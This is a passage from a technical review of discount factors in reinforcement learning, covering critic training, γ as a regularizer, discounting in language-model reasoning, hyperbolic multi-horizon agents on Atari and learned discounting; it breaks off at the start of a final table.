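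Noise is part of the explanation. The critic learns from the sum of all later rewards, which varies a lot between episodes, and a lower γ reduces this variation by giving distant rewards less weight. But a γ below 1 was still better when the researchers trained the critic on one-step targets, which are less noisy. They then gave the critic extra sampled transitions, which should reduce noise further. This did little harm with γ = 0.99, but with γ = 1 performance dropped significantly in four of six tasks. The extra transitions lead to states the critic has not trained on, so the drop suggests that a critic with γ = 1 generalizes less well.

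Zhang and colleagues trained critics to predict the plain sum of the next H rewards, to separate the effect of horizon length from that of noise. An intermediate H usually worked best when a network learned only the horizons up to H, but the longest horizon was almost always among the best when the network always learned all horizons up to 1,024 in the same shared layers. They concluded that a long horizon makes it harder for a network to learn useful internal features, and that a lower γ helps by shortening the horizon as well as reducing noise.

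The researchers next made the discounted sum the goal, in which case the theory requires the outer factor. Standard PPO, which omits this factor, still beat the corrected version, which includes it, in 8 of 12 tasks, even when both were scored by discounted reward. The researchers suspected that the correction wastes data from late in the episode that could help train the network's shared layers. They therefore built a third version that uses late data mainly to train these layers, through a second policy that never controls the robot. This version did better than the corrected one in all eight of those tasks and roughly matched standard PPO in five of them.

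In another test, they reversed the sign of the reward once γ^t fell below 0.05, which for γ = 0.99 happens after about 300 steps. These late rewards barely affect the discounted score, but standard PPO still learned from them at full strength and did much worse than both alternatives in 10 of 12 tasks. Omitting the factor γ^t thus seems to help when late steps resemble early ones and to hurt when they do not. Rewards after step 300 can therefore influence an agent's behaviour even when γ is set to 0.99.

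### Lowering γ when data are scarce

*Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) gives another reason to train with a lower γ than the task calls for. It proves that lowering γ in a common method of learning values has exactly the same effect as adding a regularizer, a penalty that discourages a model from fitting accidental features of its data.

Suppose the task calls for a discount factor γ_e, but the programmer uses a smaller γ. After each step, the algorithm changes its estimate V(s) in proportion to the error r + γV(s′) − V(s). This error is equal to

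(γ/γ_e) × [ (γ_e/γ) r + γ_e V(s′) − V(s) − ((γ_e − γ)/γ) V(s) ].

The first three terms in the bracket are the usual error for γ_e, with slightly larger rewards. The last term pulls V(s) toward zero, as a penalty of λV(s)² with λ = (γ_e − γ)/(2γ) would. For γ_e = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, λ is 0.05. If the programmer also scales the learning step size by γ/γ_e, the two methods produce identical estimates throughout training, so inspecting the estimates would not reveal whether the programmer had chosen a shorter horizon or a stronger penalty.

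Amit and colleagues tested the effect of lowering γ on 1,000 randomly generated grid worlds, scoring the estimates against the true values for γ_e = 0.99. A lower γ clearly helped when data were scarce, and it helped more when the data covered the states evenly and when the agent moved slowly between parts of the environment. On simulated robots, they limited training to 200,000 steps or fewer and scored the agents by undiscounted reward. Values of γ around 0.99 worked best with the full 200,000 steps, and lower values generally did better with fewer steps, although results varied widely between tasks.

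Two teams that care equally about the distant future may choose different values of γ because one has less data, and their agents could then differ in patience.

### Discount settings for language models

In reinforcement learning for language models, each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and the text so far is the state. For problems with checkable answers, a program called a verifier can assign the last token a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not, while all earlier tokens get a reward of 0.

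When the only reward comes at the end of an episode, the model never has to choose between a sooner and a later reward within that episode. If γ = 1, every correct answer is worth 1 regardless of length, so the expected reward is the probability of being correct. Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) use this setting as their baseline in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) also sets γ to 1 for diffusion models, which generate output by removing noise in steps, citing its short episodes and the reward at the end.

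Ayoub and colleagues multiply the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of tokens the model spends on reasoning before it answers, so a γ below 1 makes correct answers worth less the longer the model reasons. With γ = 0.999, a correct answer would be worth 0.82 after 200 reasoning tokens and 0.37 after 1,000. Another 500 tokens of reasoning would be worthwhile only if they multiplied the chance of a correct answer by at least 1.65. With γ = 0.9999, the required factor would be 1.05.

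If a model answers correctly with probability p and its correct answers take L steps on average, its expected discounted reward for γ close to 1 is approximately

p × [1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)].

Ayoub and colleagues prove that, when the discount factor γ is close enough to 1, the best policy in a finite set has the highest accuracy and, among equally accurate policies, the shortest successful answers. With a lower γ, a less accurate policy with shorter successful answers may be best.

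Some developers instead subtract a small penalty for each token, which Ayoub and colleagues argue has the same effect as discounting when γ is close to 1. The methods differ slightly for wrong answers. A fixed penalty per token gives a long wrong answer a lower reward than a short one, whereas discounting gives a reward of γ^K × 0, which is zero at any length.

Ayoub and colleagues trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on mathematics problems, from grade-school exercises (GSM8K) to competition questions. The table gives some of their results.

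| Model and test | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ < 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

The answers became clearly shorter, while most changes in accuracy were small. The gain on AIME 2025 is fewer than two of the exam's 30 problems. Accuracy stayed similar partly because the researchers considered only values of γ that matched the baseline's accuracy in training, then picked the one with the shortest answers. When they varied γ freely on another model, lower values shortened the answers further but could reduce accuracy.

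In one study, researchers discounted only the reasoning tokens. Discounting the whole response lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, because the model sometimes left out formatting that the verifier needed or dropped zeros from large numbers. A discount can also make a model stop early and lose its ability to reason, so they added a penalty for changing the policy too quickly.

### Steps are not dates

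The exponent K in this method counts tokens, not seconds or years. A discount factor can be converted to a rate per unit of time only if each step has a known duration. With γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps, which is five seconds for a robot that makes 20 decisions per second and 100 days for an agent that makes one decision per day. Doubling the robot's decision rate halves its horizon in seconds unless γ increases to about 0.995, the square root of 0.99.

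Tokens have no fixed duration. A faster computer generates the same answer in less time, but γ^K stays the same. When a model working as an agent runs a program and waits an hour for the result, the wait may use only a few tokens, whereas reading a long error message may use thousands. A discount on all tokens would therefore shrink later rewards more for a few seconds of reading than for an hour of waiting.

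The dates mentioned in an answer also do not affect the discounting. Advice to leave money invested for forty years takes about as many tokens as advice to spend it today. If the verifier rewards the patient advice, training with a low γ will teach the model to give it briefly. Setting γ = 1 weights all rewards within the episode equally, but does not make a model patient about money or dates. The objective contains no rewards after the episode. Whether training can still produce goals that extend beyond the episode is a separate question.

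The discount factor γ applies across the time steps within an episode, not across training steps, which are the successive updates to a model's parameters. It therefore does not make a reward at the ten-thousandth update count for less than one at the tenth.

### What an observer can infer from behaviour

If the training settings do not determine how an agent discounts, one might try to work backward from its choices. Skalse and Abate study what an observer can infer from watching an agent's choices for an unlimited time. The observer knows the environment, the agent's discount function and whether the agent is naive, sophisticated or committed, but not the rewards. The agent chooses somewhat randomly, and the probability of an action rises exponentially with its Q-value, so the observer can infer the differences between the Q-values of the actions in each state.

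They prove that, for naive and sophisticated agents, two reward functions produce the same behaviour exactly when their Q-values differ by an amount that depends only on the state. This leaves considerable room for error, because two such reward functions can call for different choices under exponential discounting. Suppose again that an agent discounts hyperbolically by delay with k = 1 and can take a reward of 1 at step 1. In one possible world, waiting gives no immediate reward but gives 1.8 a step later. In another, waiting gives 0.9 immediately and nothing later. The agent values waiting at 0.9 in both worlds, so it takes the 1 in both. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 should wait in the first world, where waiting is worth 1.62, and take the 1 in the second.

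Skalse and Abate show that this ambiguity arises in every environment with episodes of limited length where the agent's actions can affect which state comes next, unless d(1) equals γ. In these cases, for any true reward function, there is another that fits the observed behaviour equally well but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting. If someone learned an impatient person's goals from that person's behaviour and gave them to an agent that discounts exponentially, the agent could pursue the wrong plan.

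The task is easier for an experimenter who sets the rewards, because the agent's choices then give information about the discount function itself. Suppose an agent must make a binding choice between a reward of 1 now and a larger one later. The table shows how large the later reward must be for each of four agents to wait, with k = 1 for the hyperbolic agents.

| Agent | One-step wait, offered at step 1 | One-step wait, offered at step 10 | Two-step wait, offered at step 1 |
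| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Hyperbolic, committed | 1.5 | 1.09 | 2 |
| Hyperbolic, naive or sophisticated | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A two-step wait can distinguish the agent with γ = 0.5 from the naive and sophisticated hyperbolic agents, but one-step waits cannot. The committed agent can be identified because its threshold falls during the episode. Binding choices like these cannot separate the naive agent from the sophisticated one, so the experimenter must let the agents reconsider and observe whether they will give up reward in advance to prevent themselves from doing so.

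## Experiments with agents that learn several time horizons at once

Q-learning with a single γ discounts exponentially. An agent can discount hyperbolically by learning several value functions at once, each with its own γ, and choosing actions by a weighted sum of them. Researchers first built such agents to explain animal behaviour and later used them to play video games.

### Averaging exponential discounters

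*Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) models the brain as learning over many time horizons at once. Its simulated animal consists of many "micro-agents". Each has its own γ, drawn at random from between 0 and 1, and learns its own values with ordinary exponential discounting. The animal chooses by adding up the values that the micro-agents give to each action.

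The average weight on a reward after delay t is

∫₀¹ γ^t dγ = 1/(1 + t),

which is the hyperbola with k = 1. The curve flattens because only the patient micro-agents still give weight to distant rewards.

To check that the whole agent behaves this way, Kurth-Nelson and Redish simulated a procedure that the psychologist James Mazur had designed. The agent chooses between a lever that pays R₁ after delay D₁ and a lever that pays R₂ after delay D₂, and the experimenter adjusts D₂ until the agent picks both equally often. For an exponential discounter, D₂ is D₁ plus a constant, so one extra step on the first lever always needs one extra step on the second. For a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1,

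D₂ = (R₂/R₁)(1 + D₁) − 1,

so if the second reward is twice as large, each extra step on the first lever needs two on the second. The simulated agent followed the hyperbolic rule. Smaller populations of micro-agents gave noisier results, but the pattern survived with as few as ten.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish split a delay into a chain of one-step states and showed that the micro-agents must keep separate values for the agent to discount hyperbolically. With separate values, the weight after ten steps is the average of γ^10, which is 1/11, or about 0.091. If the micro-agents share one set of values, the averaging happens again at every step, and the weight is the average γ raised to the tenth power, (1/2)^10, or about 0.001. The agent then discounts exponentially with γ = 0.5. A single agent that applies the hyperbolic formula to each one-step delay also ends up discounting exponentially.

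### A network with one output per discount factor

Fedus and colleagues extended the method to any k and to deep neural networks. They give the value function for each γ the weight

w(γ) = (1/k) γ^(1/k − 1).

The average weight on a reward after delay t is then

∫₀¹ w(γ) γ^t dγ = (1/k) ∫₀¹ γ^(1/k + t − 1) dγ = (1/k)/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

These weights are Sozou's exponential prior over hazard rates λ, rewritten in terms of γ = e^(−λ). With k = 1, the weights are all equal, as in the model of Kurth-Nelson and Redish. With k = 0.05, half the total weight goes to values of γ above 0.966.

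Because a value function is a sum of discounted rewards, the same weights also turn exponential values into hyperbolic ones:

Q_hyp(s, a) = ∫₀¹ w(γ) Q_γ(s, a) dγ.

This equation holds only if every Q_γ describes the same policy. In the earlier choice between a reward of 1 at step 1 and a reward of 1.8 at step 2, with k = 1, the smaller reward is worth 0.5 from step 0 and the larger 0.6. If each Q_γ is instead computed for the policy that is best under its own γ, those with γ below 0.556 include the smaller reward and the others include the larger. Their average is 0.65, which is higher than the value of either plan.

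A computer can learn only finitely many value functions, so Fedus and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over chosen discount factors γ₀ < γ₁ < γ₂ and so on:

Q_hyp(s, a) ≈ Σ_i (γ_(i+1) − γ_i) w(γ_i) Q_(γ_i)(s, a).

A single network computes all the terms. Its shared layers turn the observation, such as a game screen, into a set of features. For each γ, a small output layer called a head turns these features into Q-values. Adding a head adds little computation because most of the computation happens in the shared layers.

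The spacing of the discount factors affects how closely the sum matches the hyperbola. With k = 1 and ten heads at 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, the sum gives a weight of 0.049 after 10 steps, compared with 0.091 for the hyperbola, and 0.0005 after 50 steps, compared with 0.020. Fedus and colleagues therefore place more heads close to 1. They also cap γ at γ_max, because learning can become unstable when γ is very close to 1.

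### Pathworld

In Pathworld, path i leads to a reward of i after i² steps. The agent makes one decision, which path to take, and then follows it to the end. Fedus and colleagues compared the agent's values with the rewards it could expect if every episode had a hidden hazard, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean k = 0.05. The expected reward of path i is then

i/(1 + 0.05i²).

Paths 4 and 5 tie for the best, at 20/9 (about 2.22). The table compares the true expected rewards with the values that two exponential agents would calculate.

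| Path | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 | 25 | 49 | 100 | 225 |
| Expected reward | 0.95 | 1.67 | 2.07 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.03 | 1.67 | 1.22 |
| Value with γ = 0.975 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 2.39 | 2.67 | 2.66 | 2.02 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Value with γ = 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.92 | 2.74 | 3.41 | 3.89 | 4.28 | 3.66 | 1.56 |

No single γ gives accurate values for paths of every length. With γ = 0.975, the agent overvalues medium-length paths and gives almost no value to the longest ones, which still yield reward in episodes where the hazard is low.

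The next table lists the published mean squared errors (the squared difference between estimated and true value, averaged over the paths) and the path each agent would choose. A world with 15 paths reproduces the published errors for the exponential agents.

| Discounting | Mean squared error | Path chosen | Expected reward of that path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | 0.002 | 4 or 5 | 2.22 |
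| Exponential, γ = 0.975 | 0.566 | 4 | 2.22 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 1.461 | 3 | 2.07 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | 2.253 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 2.288 | 7 | 2.03 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.75 | 2.809 | 1 | 0.95 |

An agent that used the average hazard but ignored the uncertainty would set γ = e^(−0.05), or about 0.95, and choose a path that is slightly too short.

An agent can estimate values inaccurately and still choose well. The agent with γ = 0.975 picks a best path despite its error of 0.566, and if paths 4 and 5 were closed, it would correctly choose path 6. It chooses wrongly when comparing a very short path with a very long one. If only paths 1 and 15 were open, it would take path 1, although path 15 yields about 29% more on average.

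Fedus and colleagues also tested hyperbolic agents that expected the wrong hazard. The error was 0.493 when k was twice the true value, 0.814 when it was half, and 1.281 when it was four times the true value. They conclude that hyperbolic discounting is more reliable than exponential discounting even when the agent has the wrong k. This holds for most of the exponential agents, but the one with γ = 0.975 had a lower error than two of the three mismatched hyperbolic agents.

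Another test used a hazard drawn from a uniform distribution with the same mean. The hyperbolic agent's error was 0.235, compared with 0.266 for γ = 0.975 and 4.029 for γ = 0.99. Its lead over γ = 0.975 appears to be an accident of approximating the hyperbola with a finite sum, which slightly undervalues the paths. An exact hyperbola would have an error of 0.268 on the same 15 paths.

The Pathworld experiment confirms that the approximation works and that a hyperbolic curve suits a hidden, persistent hazard. But each episode has only one decision, so the experiment cannot test whether the agent would keep to a plan.

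### Where the gain in Atari came from

Fedus and colleagues then tested Atari 2600 games, a standard benchmark for reinforcement learning. They added ten heads to Rainbow, a strong variant of Q-learning, and had the agent act on the hyperbolic sum. This agent beat ordinary Rainbow on 14 of 19 randomly chosen games, with three training runs per game.

Unlike Rainbow, the new agent learned values over several horizons and acted on hyperbolic values. To separate the effects of these two changes, the researchers trained another agent that had the same extra heads but acted only on the one with the largest γ, so its choices followed an exponential rule. This agent performed about as well as the hyperbolic one, with no significant difference.

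Most of the gain therefore came from learning the extra heads, whatever rule the agent used to choose its actions. Predicting rewards over several horizons is an auxiliary task, an extra exercise that makes the shared layers learn more useful features. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that a network handles long horizons better when its shared layers also learn short ones.

The agent that had extra heads and chose actions using exponential discounting then played 60 games. It scored higher than Rainbow on 39, lower on 18 and the same on three. Some differences were large. In Seaquest it scored about 65,000, compared with about 11,800 for Rainbow, but in Private Eye it scored about 900, compared with about 21,600. Each game had only three runs, so chance may explain part of these differences.

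The benefit also depended on the details of Rainbow's prioritized replay, which trains more often on experiences where the agent's predictions were badly wrong. Prioritized replay normally helps, but it hurt performance on four of ten games once the agent had extra heads. The researchers had set the priorities by averaging prediction errors over all heads, and early results suggested that using only the errors of the head with the largest γ worked better.

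Atari was also a poor test of whether hyperbolic choices have an advantage. The researchers say hyperbolic discounting should help when an agent faces an unknown hazard and must trade small early rewards against large later ones. Atari games have no hidden hazard that changes from episode to episode.

The ceiling on γ is a further problem. The researchers list k = 0.01 and γ_max = 0.99 as settings for their multi-horizon Atari agents. With k = 0.01, about 63% of the hyperbolic weight belongs to values of γ above 0.99, and the ceiling removes all of it. Moghimi and colleagues show that cutting off the integral at γ_max and rescaling gives the discount function

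d(t) = γ_max^t/(1 + kt).

This never exceeds γ_max^t. If the hyperbolic agent used the listed settings, it was less patient at every delay than an exponential agent with γ = 0.99.

| Delay in steps | 10 | 100 | 500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.01 | 0.909 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.366 | 0.007 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.01, cut off at γ = 0.99 | 0.822 | 0.183 | 0.001 |

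The value of γ_max also matters in Pathworld, where lowering it from 0.999 to 0.99 raised the error from 0.002 to 0.233. The Atari comparison therefore provides little evidence about the long tail that distinguishes a hyperbola from an exponential curve.

*Q(γ_H)* (Albelaihi and Altahhan, 2026) also found no consistent advantage in a small test of several agents on three simple control tasks, with ten runs each. The hyperbolic agent beat both standard single-γ agents by about 2% on one task, lost to both on another and finished between them on the third. However, it weighted its heads equally rather than by w(γ), so it may not have discounted hyperbolically.

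### An agent without a clock

Schultheis and colleagues object that the policy of Fedus and colleagues is static, meaning that it depends on the current state but not on how much time has passed. Moghimi and colleagues call the method theoretically incoherent, because the agent restarts its hyperbolic discount curve at every step and so need not maximize any single objective fixed at the start. Lesmana and Pun also describe the agent as time-inconsistent.

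Ko and Huh point out that only exponential weights are both multiplicative and dependent on delay alone. Fedus and colleagues use weights that depend only on delay. Schultheis and colleagues and Moghimi and colleagues instead use multiplicative weights, which require a clock.

"Incoherent" is too strong a word if all the heads predict the results of the policy the agent will actually follow. In that case, a policy that chooses the best action by the agent's own values at every step is the sophisticated agent's policy.

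Moghimi and colleagues turn the multi-horizon agent into a start-based one by changing the weights as the episode proceeds. If head i has weight w_i at the start, its weight at step t is

w_(i,t) = w_i γ_i^t / Σ_j w_j γ_j^t.

Patient heads gain influence because γ_i^t shrinks more slowly for them. Bayes' rule shifts a survivor's beliefs toward low hazards in the same way.

Offered a reward of 1 at step 1 or 1.8 at step 2, the delay-based agent plans to wait but takes the smaller reward at step 1, because all its heads still have equal weight. The new formula makes each head's weight at step 1 proportional to its γ. Waiting is then worth 1.2, so the agent waits as planned.

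### Two meanings of "preference reversal"

Schultheis and colleagues say that the static agent fails to model preference reversals over time. This is confusing because economists use "preference reversal" differently, and their standard example of an agent that reverses its preferences is a delay-based hyperbolic one.

Economists, like Kurth-Nelson and Redish, use "preference reversal" to mean a switch from a larger, later reward to a smaller, sooner one as both draw near. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) gives the example of a naive planner who sets out for a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way, not having foreseen that it would be irresistible up close.

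Schultheis and colleagues describe agents that become more patient as time passes. In one of their simulations, an agent can spend its income for an immediate reward or invest it for future interest, while facing an unknown risk that the episode will end. It spends at first, then invests once it has survived long enough that the risk is probably low. In another, an agent on a line moves to a small reward nearby, waits there, and then sets off for a larger one further away. Both agents follow the plan that was best at the start.

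Given the stranger's offer, the delay-based agent reverses its preference in the economists' sense, because it plans to wait but then takes the million on day 365. The start-based agent reverses its preference only in the sense used by Schultheis and colleagues, because it responds differently to the same offer on day 0 and day 365. Schultheis and colleagues criticize the static agent because its response to the same offer cannot change over time.

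Moghimi and colleagues use the term "preference reversal" more loosely. In one of their simulations, an agent invests money for 30 periods and can buy one goal halfway through or, for a higher price, another at the end that is worth twice as much. A risk-neutral hyperbolic agent with k = 0.05 bought the early goal in 44% of episodes, compared with 28% for an exponential agent with γ = 0.99. The researchers take this as a sign of impatience and preference reversals, but impatience alone could explain the difference. Over the 15 periods between the goals, the hyperbolic agent discounts by 30% and the exponential agent by only 14%. An exponential agent with γ = 0.976 would also discount by 30%, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the discount curve's shape.

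### Start-based weights on Atari

Moghimi and colleagues then tested their start-based agent on 50 Atari games, with three runs per game and 40 million training frames per run. Both this agent and the delay-based agent had ten heads, k = 0.05 and γ_max = 0.999. Ten heads seemed enough because, in a small grid world where the researchers could calculate the best plan exactly, the approximation found that plan in one of three hyperbolic cases with three heads, two with six, and all three with ten.

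The start-based agent scored higher than the delay-based one on 39 of the 50 games. The mean improvement was 39.89% and the median 18.14%. The researchers attribute the improvement to time consistency, but the start-based agent also received the current time step as an extra input.

A control agent received the time step but kept the delay-based weights. The start-based agent still outperformed this control on 33 games, but the mean improvement fell to 15.73% and the median to 8.02%. Access to the time step may therefore account for more than half of the original gain.

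The start-based agent was also compared with two exponential agents. One learned a single horizon with γ = 0.99. The other learned all ten horizons but chose actions using the head with the largest γ, like the control agent of Fedus and colleagues.

| Comparison | Games won, of 50 | Median improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start-based over delay-based | 39 | 18.14% |
| Start-based over delay-based with clock | 33 | 8.02% |
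| Start-based over exponential, one horizon | 40 | 51.3% |
| Start-based over exponential, ten horizons | 36 | 17.0% |
| Exponential, ten horizons over one | 30 | 9.6% |

The last row again shows a benefit from learning several horizons, although the agent with ten horizons also acted on a larger γ. The fourth row compares two agents that learned the same ten horizons, and it seems to be the clearest evidence so far that hyperbolic weights themselves improve performance. But neither exponential agent received the time step, so the comparison cannot show how much of the advantage comes from the discount curve.

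Even the comparison between the two hyperbolic agents with clocks does not isolate the effect of consistency, because the agents also differ in patience. The published formula for the discount factors gives one head that counts only the immediate reward and nine with γ between about 0.945 and 0.9985. In the start-based agent, the head with the largest γ has about 1% of the total weight at the start, 7% at step 100 and 46% at step 1,000. At step 1,000, this agent gives a reward 100 steps ahead about 80% of the weight of an immediate one, while the delay-based agent gives it 12% at every step.

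Late points add as much to the game score as early ones, so an agent that grows more patient may do better because its choices come closer to maximizing the score. Patience cannot be the whole explanation, because the exponential agent that acts on the most patient head still lost on 36 games. That agent gives a reward 100 steps ahead about 86% of the weight of an immediate one throughout the game. A longer horizon is harder to learn, and the start-based agent may benefit from beginning with a short one.

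### The designers chose the curve

In all of these experiments, the researchers set the discount factors and the rule for combining them before training. The networks learned how much reward to expect over each horizon, but training did not change the discount curve. When such an agent discounts hyperbolically, it does so because the researchers built in that formula, so its choices are not evidence that learning produces hyperbolic discounting.

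When Kurth-Nelson and Redish drew more of the micro-agents' discount factors from the patient end of the range, the whole agent discounted more slowly, and when they drew more from the impatient end, it discounted faster. They suggest that such differences might explain why smokers, problem gamblers and drug abusers discount faster, but their simulations do not show how a person acquires a particular mix.

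The Atari scores are only indirect evidence on this question. If start-based hyperbolic weights reliably earned more reward than exponential ones, training that could adjust the weights might shift them toward the hyperbolic form. As a next step, Moghimi and colleagues propose letting agents learn the weights.

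## Experiments in which agents learn how much to discount

Some systems adjust their discounting during training, keeping the settings that lead to more reward. Early systems adjusted a single discount factor, γ. A more recent one learns how to weight several horizons in each state.

### Learning a single γ

Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, improve γ by following a gradient, just as training improves the network's parameters θ. The agent updates its network from θ to θ′ on one batch of experience, using its current γ. It then tests the new network on another batch, using a reference value γ′ that never changes. If J′ is the test result, the effect of γ on it is

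∂J′/∂γ = (∂J′/∂θ′) × (dθ′/dγ),

and the agent nudges γ in the direction that would have improved the result. The learned γ is therefore whatever setting helps the network learn best, by a standard that the designers chose.

In a small demonstration by Xu and colleagues, an agent predicted the total reward along a chain of ten steps. Half of the steps always paid 0.1, and the other half paid a random amount that averaged zero. The researchers set γ′ to 1, so the test counted all rewards equally, and let γ differ between states. γ became high in the states with reliable rewards and low in the noisy ones. The low values kept noise out of the predictions and did not express a preference for early reward.

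On 57 Atari games, the researchers learned one γ per game, because letting it vary between states had brought no significant benefit in early trials. They scored agents from 0% for random play to 100% for human performance. In tests that began from positions in human games, the median score was 144% with γ fixed at 0.99 and 233% with a learned γ and a reference value of 0.99. Fixing γ at 0.995 raised the score to 212%, so part of the gain did not require learning γ. Learning γ with 0.995 as the reference value raised the score further, to 268%. The researchers plot γ over time for each game but don't report a value on which it generally settled.

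The networks also needed γ as an input. Without it, the median score was only 183%, probably because values learned under an earlier γ become wrong when γ changes. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) later extended the method to learn the whole update target, which normally includes γ.

*Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presents a simpler approach. Its agent, the first to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games, learns 32 policies at once, with γ between 0.99 and 0.9999. This gives effective horizons of 100 to 10,000 steps, or about 7 seconds to 11 minutes of play. At the start of each episode, a bandit algorithm picks one policy, favouring those with high undiscounted scores over recent whole episodes but still trying others.

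The agent's choice of γ depended on the game. In Skiing, where the only reward comes at the end and reflects every gate missed, it quickly settled on a high γ. In Hero, it generally chose a low one. In Gravitar and several other games, it started with low values and moved to higher ones during training.

These choices may not reflect discounting alone, because the policies also differ in how heavily they weight a bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations. Policies with a low γ weight it heavily, so an early preference for them may be a preference for exploration. A simpler agent without the bonus used the same kind of bandit to choose only γ. It beat the human benchmark on 54 games and had a median score of 2,358%, compared with 52 games and 1,458% for a version with a fixed γ. But the agent that chose γ also learned several horizons at once, which Fedus and colleagues found helpful even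 when an agent acts on only one of them.

### The best horizon for a task

In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) let an agent combine several horizons within an episode, using a mixture that can differ from state to state.

They first measured which single horizon works best in three grid worlds. Their agent is tabular, meaning it stores a separate value for each combination of position, direction and action instead of using a neural network. They tried γ = 1 and nine lower values, whose effective horizons double from 2 to 512 steps. They scored the agents mainly by total undiscounted reward.

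| Task | Rewards | Step limit | Best effective horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foraging | 40 items worth 1 each | 5,000 | 16 to 32 steps |
| Goal reaching | A goal worth 40; 40 lava cells that cost 0.1 each | 2,500 | 32 to 512 steps |
| Four Rooms | A jackpot worth 36 that disappears after 2,116 steps; eight items worth 0.5 each | 6,250 | 128 steps |

In the foraging task, the researchers scattered the items around two points at opposite ends of the grid. The best effective horizon was 16 steps when the items lay close to these points and 32 steps when they lay further apart. Reducing the number of items around each point from 20 to 2 also favoured longer horizons, especially when the items were widely scattered.

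The best discount thus depended on the timing of rewards. The longer the agent had to travel between them, the further ahead it needed to look. Although γ = 1 matches the scoring rule exactly, it was not the best choice in any of the three tasks. A shorter horizon than the true goal implies seems to have made learning easier, as in Zhang and colleagues' robot experiments. In the foraging task, for example, the agent's table does not record which items it has already collected, so its predictions about the distant future are bound to be unreliable.

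As an agent's horizon lengthens, its choice between two options can switch and then switch back. In an example from Samiei and colleagues, an agent can take 10 immediately or follow a path that pays 0, then 50, then −50. With discount factor γ, the path is worth 50γ − 50γ², which exceeds 10 only if γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72, so very impatient and very patient agents both take the 10.

### A gate that weights the horizons

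The adaptive agent learns a table Q_i for each discount factor γ_i, using ordinary discounted updates. It acts on a weighted average,

Q_mix(s, a) = Σ_i w_i(s) Q_i(s, a),

where the weights are positive and sum to 1. A small network called the gate computes the weights from the current state. The gate learns from an undiscounted error,

δ = r + Q_mix(s′, a′) − Q_mix(s, a),

where the middle term is an average over the actions a′ that the agent might take next. Before turning its outputs into weights, the gate gives each horizon a score. Training changes the score of horizon i in proportion to

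δ × w_i(s) × (Q_i(s, a) − Q_mix(s, a)).

If things turn out better than the mixture predicted, weight shifts toward the horizons that had predicted more.

This rule may not find the best horizon. Suppose a reward of 1 lies ten steps ahead. A perfectly accurate table with γ = 0.938 values it at 0.527 now and 0.562 one step later, so its undiscounted error is 0.035, while an equally accurate table with γ = 1 has no error. Samiei and colleagues give conditions under which the gate settles on the horizon that earns the most reward, but one condition is that this horizon's table has the smallest undiscounted error. If all the tables are accurate and γ = 1 is among them, that condition can hold only when γ = 1 is the best choice. When the gate settles on a shorter horizon, a likely reason is that the long-horizon values are still inaccurate.

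The researchers trained the adaptive agent on the three tasks in sequence, for 4,000 episodes each, and repeated this with ten random seeds. At each switch they reset the amount of random exploration and set a learning rate chosen for the new task, so the agent had some help adapting. It scored between 36 and 40 points out of 40, about as well as agents with the best single γ.

The gate's weights were less convincing than the scores. In the foraging task, the gate gave most of its weight to effective horizons between 2 and 32 steps. In goal reaching, it favoured a horizon that worked well on its own in eight of the ten seeds. But seven of the ten candidate horizons worked well on their own, so a gate that picked at random would have favoured one of them in seven seeds on average.

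Four Rooms was a harder test because only three of the candidate horizons were good. The gate settled on 128 steps in two seeds, 64 in one and 32 in another. In the other five, it favoured horizons that had performed substantially worse on their own. The paper describes only these nine seeds. Random selection would have found a good horizon in about three of them, and the gate found one in four, so there is little evidence here that it could identify good horizons.

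Even so, the agent learned to collect the jackpot with every seed, though it sometimes favoured a γ that could not do so on its own. Samiei and colleagues suggest that the mixture captures more about the task than a single discount factor can. Another possible explanation is that the agent reused values from the two earlier tasks, where it had learned to reach a distant goal and gather nearby items. The researchers have not compared their method with other ways of adapting γ or tried it with neural networks instead of tables.

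### The shape of a learned discount function

All the tables in the mixture predict the results of the same policy, so the agent's discount function in state s is

d_s(t) = Σ_i w_i(s) γ_i^t.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish chose a fixed mixture that makes such a sum hyperbolic, but a gate that learns its weights from reward may not learn that mixture. The table compares a hypothetical gate that gives equal weight to γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.992 with an exponential curve and a hyperbola that discount by the same amount over the first step.

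| Delay in steps | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
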